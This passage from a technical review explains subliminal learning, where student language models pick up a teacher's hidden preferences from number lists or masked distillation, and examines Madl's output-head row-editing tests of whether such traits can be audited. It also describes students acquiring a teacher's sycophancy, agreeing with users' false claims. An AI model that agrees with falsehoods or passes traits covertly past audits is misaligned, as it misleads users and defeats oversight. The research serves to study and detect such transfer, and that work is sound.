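B and A are thin matrices, and α is a fixed scale. The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the correction can use. In Qwen2.5-7B, a student of the cat-loving teacher mentioned cats in 39% of its answers at rank 8, compared with 9.5% before training. The figure was 10.7% at rank 2 and 1.2% at rank 256. The effect peaked at other ranks for other animals. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

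The effect also depended on the prompt. At rank 32, a student of a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training, and 12.9% with an empty one. Applying the LoRA corrections only at the word "Qwen" in that system prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, and the early feed-forward blocks accounted for most of it. Nief and colleagues kept the output head frozen, so its row overlaps were the same at every rank and with every prompt. Whether "wolf" becomes more likely therefore depends on the layers before the output head, even if an overlap contributes to the final step.

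*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of what the body learns. They find that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. When they cancelled the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Cancelling the student's vector after training removed more than half of the preference.

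A steering vector can link tokens whose rows don't overlap. Suppose "owl" has the row (1, 0) and "087" has the row (0, 1), and later layers turn the steering vector into a change of (1, 1) in the final hidden state. Adding the vector then raises both tokens' logits equally. If the student could adjust the final hidden state freely, training on "087" would move it along (0, 1) and leave the logit for "owl" unchanged. But if the easiest way to fit the numbers is to strengthen the existing vector, the logit for "owl" rises too. This internal dependency would remain even if any row overlap were removed. It would also explain the results for LoRA, because a student with few available directions may have to reuse the teacher's, while a student with many can learn the numbers separately.

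Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. But they report that it fails with plain gradient descent, whereas Nief and colleagues got similar results whether they used plain gradient descent or the usual optimizer.

Other experiments show that transfer doesn't require LoRA. Hu and colleagues trained only the student's input embedding matrix, without a low-rank limit, and got stronger transfer than with standard LoRA. This also worked in Llama 3 models, where the standard method had produced little transfer. They also developed a way to search for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. The search usually recovered a prompt naming the teacher's animal, including from datasets that had failed to change the student. Those datasets therefore contained information about the animal that the student hadn't learned, which counts against a suggestion by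 Zur and colleagues that transfer fails when no numbers are strongly entangled with the animal.

A small image classifier is a counterexample to both LoRA and the softmax bottleneck as general explanations. Chauhan and Shah, following a design by Cloud and colleagues, trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits with ten of its 13 outputs. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three spare outputs on random noise. The student recognized digits with 54% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, although nobody had trained its digit outputs. The network's last hidden layer has 512 numbers, more than enough for 13 independent output rows, and the training was not low-rank. In a related run, freezing the student's output layer lowered accuracy only from 42% to 38%, while freezing its input layer lowered it to 15%.

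Hu and colleagues found that training only a language model's head, its output matrix, had no effect comparable to training only the input embeddings. This doesn't settle the head's role, because the entanglement hypothesis doesn't predict transfer from training the head alone. Under that hypothesis, training changes the body, and the head's fixed rows turn that change into a higher score for "owl". Training the head alone uses only the head-update term of the one-step training formula, which contains no row overlap. A direct test has to change the overlap itself, as *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) does by editing the preferred token's row.

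## Removing one token's overlap: a test of where a hidden preference travels

In the June 2026 preprint *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Tamas Madl trains a student that never gets a training signal about one token and finds that the student comes to favour that token anyway. Madl then edits the token's row of the output head directly, which the owl experiments did not do, to see whether the preference disappears.

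### A student that never trains on the preferred token

The main experiments use Pythia-410M, which has an untied head and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has a tied head and about 248,000 tokens. To make a teacher, Madl fine-tunes one of these models to favour a single word, such as "seven" or "owl", and stops once the word's probability passes about 0.20. The student starts as a copy of the original model. In distillation, it trains on strings of random tokens to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In masked-token distillation, the loss leaves out the preferred token for both teacher and student, so the student learns only how the teacher divides the remaining probability among the other tokens.

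The masked word still becomes far more likely. On neutral prompts, its probability rises from about 0.00007 to an average of 0.51 across five Pythia teachers and 0.62 across three Qwen teachers. For ten single-token brand names, the Pythia average is 0.40, about 2,500 times the starting value, with individual results ranging from 0.09 to 0.75. For names that take several tokens, only the first token transfers.

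The formula for one training step shows how row overlap could cause this. Each error pushes the hidden state along a token's row, and masking removes the error for the preferred token τ. The push is therefore

Σ_{j≠τ} (q_j − p_j) w_j

where q and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities, rescaled so that all tokens other than τ sum to one. The row of τ doesn't appear. But τ's logit still changes by w_τ · Δh, so if the body carries each push over without changing its direction, τ's logit rises in proportion to

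Σ_{j≠τ} (q_j − p_j)(w_τ · w_j)

Suppose "eight" has the row (1, 0), "chair" has (−1, 0) and the masked word "seven" has (0.8, 0.6). The hidden state starts at (0, 0). If the teacher gives "eight" nine times the probability of "chair", the student can match that ratio by moving the hidden state to (1.1, 0). This raises the logit of "seven" by 0.88 and its probability from 0.33 to 0.42. The loss excludes "seven", so it does not counteract this increase.

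In the Pythia student with "seven" masked, the tokens that gained most were other number words, including "eight", "nine" and "six". With "owl" masked, they included "eagle" and other spellings of "owl". Across all the other tokens, the rise in a token's logit had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the cosine between its row and the masked row. That fits the overlap explanation, but number words are also related in meaning, so the body might raise them together regardless of overlap.

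### Taking the neighbours out of the row

To test this, Madl makes the masked token's row orthogonal to the rows of its closest neighbours, the tokens with the highest cosines. If the matrix N has one neighbour's row in each of its rows, the standard projection formula for the new row is

w′ = w − Nᵀ(NNᵀ)⁻¹N w

With a single neighbour n, this becomes w − (w · n / |n|²) n. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) applied the same subtraction to training gradients in a small image classifier. Removing the part of the gradient aligned with the teacher's trait largely stopped the trait from transferring.

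When there are several neighbours, subtracting the row's overlap with each one separately gives the wrong result, because the neighbours also overlap with one another. For example, if the row is (1, 1, 1) and the neighbours are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), separate subtractions leave (−1, 0, 1), which still has a dot product of −1 with the first neighbour. The full formula gives (0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to both.

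The edit leaves the student's body and every other row unchanged, so only the masked token's logit can change. For comparison, Madl removes the same number of randomly chosen directions from the row.

| Student and masked token | Probability before | After removing neighbours | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, number and animal words | 0.51 | Below 0.001 | Unchanged |
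| Pythia-410M, brand names | 0.40 | At most 0.0003 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-6.9B, one word | 0.54 | 0.0000004 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, words | 0.62 | About 0 | Unchanged |
| RedPajama-3B, taught by Pythia | 0.58 | About 0 | Unchanged |

The Pythia-410M result held for all five teachers and for eight words that differed in frequency and form. Removing only part of the overlap lowered the probability less. For RedPajama, the 0.58 is an average over twelve words, and Madl edited four of them.

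The random edit shows that the preference can survive the removal of 40 directions, but it isn't a fully matched control because it removes less of the row than the neighbour edit does. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the size of Pythia-410M's hidden state, 40 random directions contain on average only 4% of a row's squared length. Forty close neighbours would contain much more. The random edit also isn't always harmless. In a separate test on five offensive words, it removed between 37% and 92% of the effect, while the neighbour edit removed nearly all of it.

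Madl also checked whether the edit damaged the model. When the loss included the preferred word, the Pythia-410M student gave it a probability of 0.93, with or without the edit. Perplexity on neutral text stayed at 24.4, and the model's top prediction was the same at every position. At 6.9 billion parameters, the supervised probability stayed at 1.00 and perplexity at 31.9. The supervised result is the most useful because it shows that the edited row can still produce a high probability. The perplexity and top-prediction checks are easy to pass, since changing one row changes only one of about 50,000 logits.

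### What else the edit changes

As Madl acknowledges, orthogonalizing a row also shortens it. In the example, removing the overlap with "eight" changes the row for "seven" from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), so its length drops from 1 to 0.6. The word "seven" might then lose probability simply because a shorter row gives smaller logits.

The edit's effect also depends on whether the rows are centred, which the preprint doesn't discuss. Adding (0, 2) to all three rows in the example changes no prediction, but it does change the edit. The row for "seven" becomes (0.8, 2.6), and making it orthogonal to the new row for "eight" leaves (−0.4, 0.2). At the hidden state (1.1, 0), the logit of "seven" is then −0.44 instead of 0. If real rows share a large common part, removing the neighbours from one row may also remove some of that common part, which every other token keeps. Centring the rows before the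 edit would avoid this.

A tied head complicates the test because the edit also changes the word's input vector. This doesn't affect the result if the test prompts don't contain the word. But the masked word can appear among the random tokens during training, and its row can then change because it also serves as an input vector, so the row can still play a part in training. For this reason, Madl treats the untied Pythia models as the clean case and didn't run the edit on brand names in Qwen, where their probability reached 0.76.

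### Adding probability to the neighbours

One way to avoid the shortening problem is to leave the row alone and change what the student learns. Neighbour-mass injection does this without a teacher that has a preference. Madl takes the original model's predictions, adds some probability to the chosen word's neighbours, and trains a student to match the result with the chosen word masked.

Adding a total probability of 0.2 to the neighbours of a word raised the word's own probability from about 0.00007 to 0.07, and adding 0.4 raised it to 0.13. When the same amount went to random tokens of similar frequency, the word's probability stayed at or below 0.0002. In tests of five words each in Pythia-410M, Qwen3.5-0.8B and RedPajama-3B, adding probability to the neighbours gave the word a probability of 0.06 to 0.16, compared with less than 0.0005 for random tokens. The neighbours alone can therefore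 create a preference, but the resulting probability is much lower than the 0.51 from a real teacher.

The opposite experiment removes the neighbours from the loss along with the preferred word. In one Pythia-410M run, the word's probability fell from 0.49 to 0.33 with five neighbours masked, 0.21 with 20 and 0.03 with 100. Masking equally frequent random tokens left it at 0.49. In another version, the student received the teacher's scores for the neighbours and the original model's scores for all other tokens, and the word still reached 0.44.

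Since the row stays intact in all of these runs, its length can't explain the results. But the results don't show that the link is in the head, because training a student to output "eight" and "nine" more often might strengthen some computation that the body uses for all number words, which would make "seven" more likely too.

### Reading one student through different rows

Madl used substitute rows to address this second possibility. In an untied model, the masked token's row plays no part in training, so Madl can train one student and then try any row in that token's place without changing the body. Madl tested 27 rows, chosen for their cosines with the average direction of the neighbours.

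Rows with no overlap, including the orthogonalized row, a random direction and the row of an unrelated token, gave the word no extra probability. Across all 27 rows, a higher cosine generally meant a larger rise in the logit, with a rank correlation of 0.73 in Pythia-410M and 0.62 in Pythia-6.9B. Probability was less regular, dropping again for rows almost identical to the neighbours' rows because the word then shared its probability with those neighbours.

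The unrelated token's row best answers the shortening objection because it is an ordinary, unshortened row. The rise did not survive orthogonalizing the row for "seven", which is evidence that the student's body had not learned to promote "seven" itself, as opposed to number words in general. If it had, the hidden state should also have moved along the part of the row that "seven" doesn't share with its neighbours, and the rise would have survived the edit.

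The link between the masked word and its neighbours is therefore largely a head-induced dependency. Some ambiguity remains, because the body could promote "seven" by writing only along the directions that number words share. Removing the overlap would erase that contribution too, just as it erased part of what the body wrote for B in the three-token example.

### The body still supplies the movement

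Madl describes the preference as "carried" by the geometry of the output head, meaning that it needs the row overlap to show up in the model's predictions, not that it is stored in the head. The body has to move the hidden state first. When Madl froze the head and trained only the body, the masked word still reached 0.54. Combining a trained student's body with the original model's head gave 0.48, while training only the head produced no preference. These results agree with those of Hu and colleagues, whose standard students also have a frozen head.

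In a regression on six words, the average change in the hidden state, multiplied by the original head, accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's logit rose. Madl concludes that a steering vector and row overlap are two descriptions of one mechanism, since the body shifts the hidden state in one direction and the head's rows determine which tokens' logits rise. The conclusion is reasonable, but the 99.5% is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Logits are linear in the hidden state, so if the head hardly changes, the average change in the logits must nearly equal the head times the average change in the hidden state. The figure would be high even if the hidden state moved in a different direction on every prompt.

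Whether the head is needed also depends on how the preference is measured. Here the measure is a token's probability, which a model can produce only through its head. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, measured a preference without using the head. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B students on number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, then used each student to process prompts for an image generator that receives only hidden states. On four prompts about a loved animal, the share of cat pictures was 16.5 percentage points higher than with the original model.

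The head still played a part in training those students, because the learning signal passes through its rows. But after training, the hidden states contained enough information about cats to affect the pictures without the head. The effect didn't extend to every trait, since students of teachers that loved a colour or an art style changed the pictures by less than one percentage point.

### Where the overlap comes from

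The preprint's results on model size fit poorly with Madl's explanation that the softmax bottleneck causes the overlap. Larger Pythia models have more dimensions for about the same number of tokens, so their rows need not overlap as much. If a shortage of dimensions were the cause, the masked word should gain less in larger models. After subtracting the rise in comparable control tokens, Madl found that it gained 0.02 at 70 million parameters, 0.51 at 410 million, 0.65 at 1.4 billion and 0.57 at 6.9 billion.

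Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma-3-1B have almost the same ratio of hidden size to vocabulary, but the masked word reached 0.79 in Qwen and 0.02 in Gemma. Weaker teachers in the Gemma runs may explain part of that gap. Training is a more likely source of the overlap than a shortage of dimensions, because it gives related words similar rows even when there is room to separate them.

The same neighbours also recur in models trained separately. Madl listed the 40 closest neighbours of various tokens in Pythia-410M and in a sibling model trained on the same data with duplicates removed. On average, 66% of the tokens that appeared on either list appeared on both. This would explain why a Pythia teacher could pass a preference to RedPajama-3B, an independently trained model that shares only its tokenizer. Transfer averaged 0.58, compared with 0.53 for students that started from the teacher's own base model.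 Subliminal learning from number lists, by contrast, works best when teacher and student have the same base.

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Learning Through Noise*, using classifiers of handwritten digits. They find that transfer depends on compatible output heads and doesn't require the teacher and student to start from closely matched weights. Their networks have only a few outputs, so the experiments don't test overlap between words.

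Overlap seems to be necessary for the masked preference, but its size doesn't predict how strong the preference will be. In Qwen, more overlap seemed to mean more transfer among a few words that Madl picked to cover a wide range of overlaps. When Madl instead chose 50 words per model without regard to overlap, the rank correlation between overlap and transfer was −0.17 in Qwen and 0.16 in Pythia. The masked word's gain also depends on how far and in which direction the body moves, and the rows alone can't show that.

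### Agreement with false claims

Other preferences don't need the overlap. Madl ran a similar experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. The teacher was a version of Gemma-3-1B trained to agree with factual claims. The students learned from its predictions on prompts containing such claims, with words like "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" masked. To avoid counting a general habit of saying "yes", Madl measured

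Δ agreement with false claims − Δ agreement with true claims

where Δ is the change from the original model. Across three runs, the students acquired 0.63 of the teacher's effect.

The table compares this with the masked-word experiments. The middle column gives the word's probability, and the right-hand column gives the share of the teacher's effect.

| Test | Masked word | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
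| Also masking the closest neighbours | 0.49 to 0.03 | 0.63 to 0.59 |
| Training only the body | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Training only the head | No preference | 0.08, or 0.21 with longer training |
| Student's body with the original head | 0.48 | About the same as the full student |

Only the first test separates the two cases. In the other three, the body is what matters in both. Masking the neighbours nearly eliminates the preference for a word but hardly affects sycophancy, so the sycophantic student must be learning from a signal spread over many other tokens. Sycophancy also persisted after masking up to a thousand of the tokens that best predicted agreement, along with their neighbours, and after orthogonalizing the rows of the tokens whose probabilities had risen most.

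Madl wrote a preference directly into the head of a Pythia model to check that swapping heads could detect a preference located there. This time the preference followed the head, with a probability of 1.00 with the altered head on the original body and 0.0001 with the original head on the altered model's body.

The sycophancy result also held in Qwen2.5-3B and for the opposite behaviour, disagreeing with users regardless of the facts. Across these combinations, students acquired 0.49 to 0.69 of the teacher's effect. Training only the body gave 0.55 to 0.73, and training only the head gave 0.04 to 0.21. When a separate model judged free-form replies for sycophancy, body-only students kept 0.57 of the effect in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.82 in Gemma-3-4B, while head-only students kept none. The judge couldn't distinguish disagreement from a neutral refusal to take sides, so it couldn't measure the opposite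 behaviour.

The two experiments measure different things, so they aren't perfectly comparable. If the body pushed every hidden state in the same direction, row overlap would raise "yes" about equally after true and false claims, and the subtraction would remove most of that rise. The sycophancy measure is therefore less sensitive to the kind of effect that the masked-word experiments detect. The sycophancy prompts also contained claims like those in the test, whereas the masked-word prompts were random tokens. The test used only about 20 facts. Still, the swaps of heads and bodies are good evidence that the body learned to treat true and false claims differently. It is less clear what the body learned. When Madl removed the part of the student's weight change that lay along the teacher's weight change, 80–88% of the effect remained.

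### From number words to owls

In the masked-word experiments, the linked tokens are mostly related in meaning, such as "seven" and "eight" or "owl" and "eagle". The owl hypothesis is a harder case because it links an animal to an unrelated number. Madl's closest experiment to this uses number lists. The teacher prefers one digit, and the loss masks that digit. In Pythia-410M, the digit's probability rose to 0.017, about 110 times its starting value, and orthogonalizing the digit's row removed the rise.

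Even here, 36 of the digit's 40 closest neighbours were other number tokens, so the number lists contained the tokens that overlap with it. The effect was also small, and Madl doesn't claim that overlap is the main way number lists transmit the preference. The divergence tokens that Schrodi and colleagues identified may account for more of the transfer.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) also suggests that particular number tokens play a limited role. Across 12 settings in Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao and Zhong tested several ways of predicting how much a student would come to favour each trait. Two predictions, based on the token entanglement idea, used the items most likely to bring out a trait when placed in a prompt. Their correlations with the observed transfer ranged from −0.13 to 0.44, compared with 0.35 to 0.81 for a prediction based on steering vectors. This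 isn't a direct test of row overlap, because the entangled items were identified by prompting and not from the output layer's rows.

The row-edit result so far comes from one preprint by a single author. Zhao and Zhong cite it but don't repeat the experiment, and no independent replication is known. Repeating it should be fairly easy, because Madl has released most of the code and says that each language-model experiment takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. A replication would have to match the original numerical precision, though, because storing the weights in a 16-bit format during training cut the masked word's probability in Pythia from 0.51 to 0.04.

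The same edit could test the owl hypothesis in a trained student. A researcher could train a Llama 3.1 student on an owl-loving teacher's number lists, then make the row for "owl" orthogonal to the rows for the numbers the teacher favoured. If the student still preferred owls, the link would have to run through the body.
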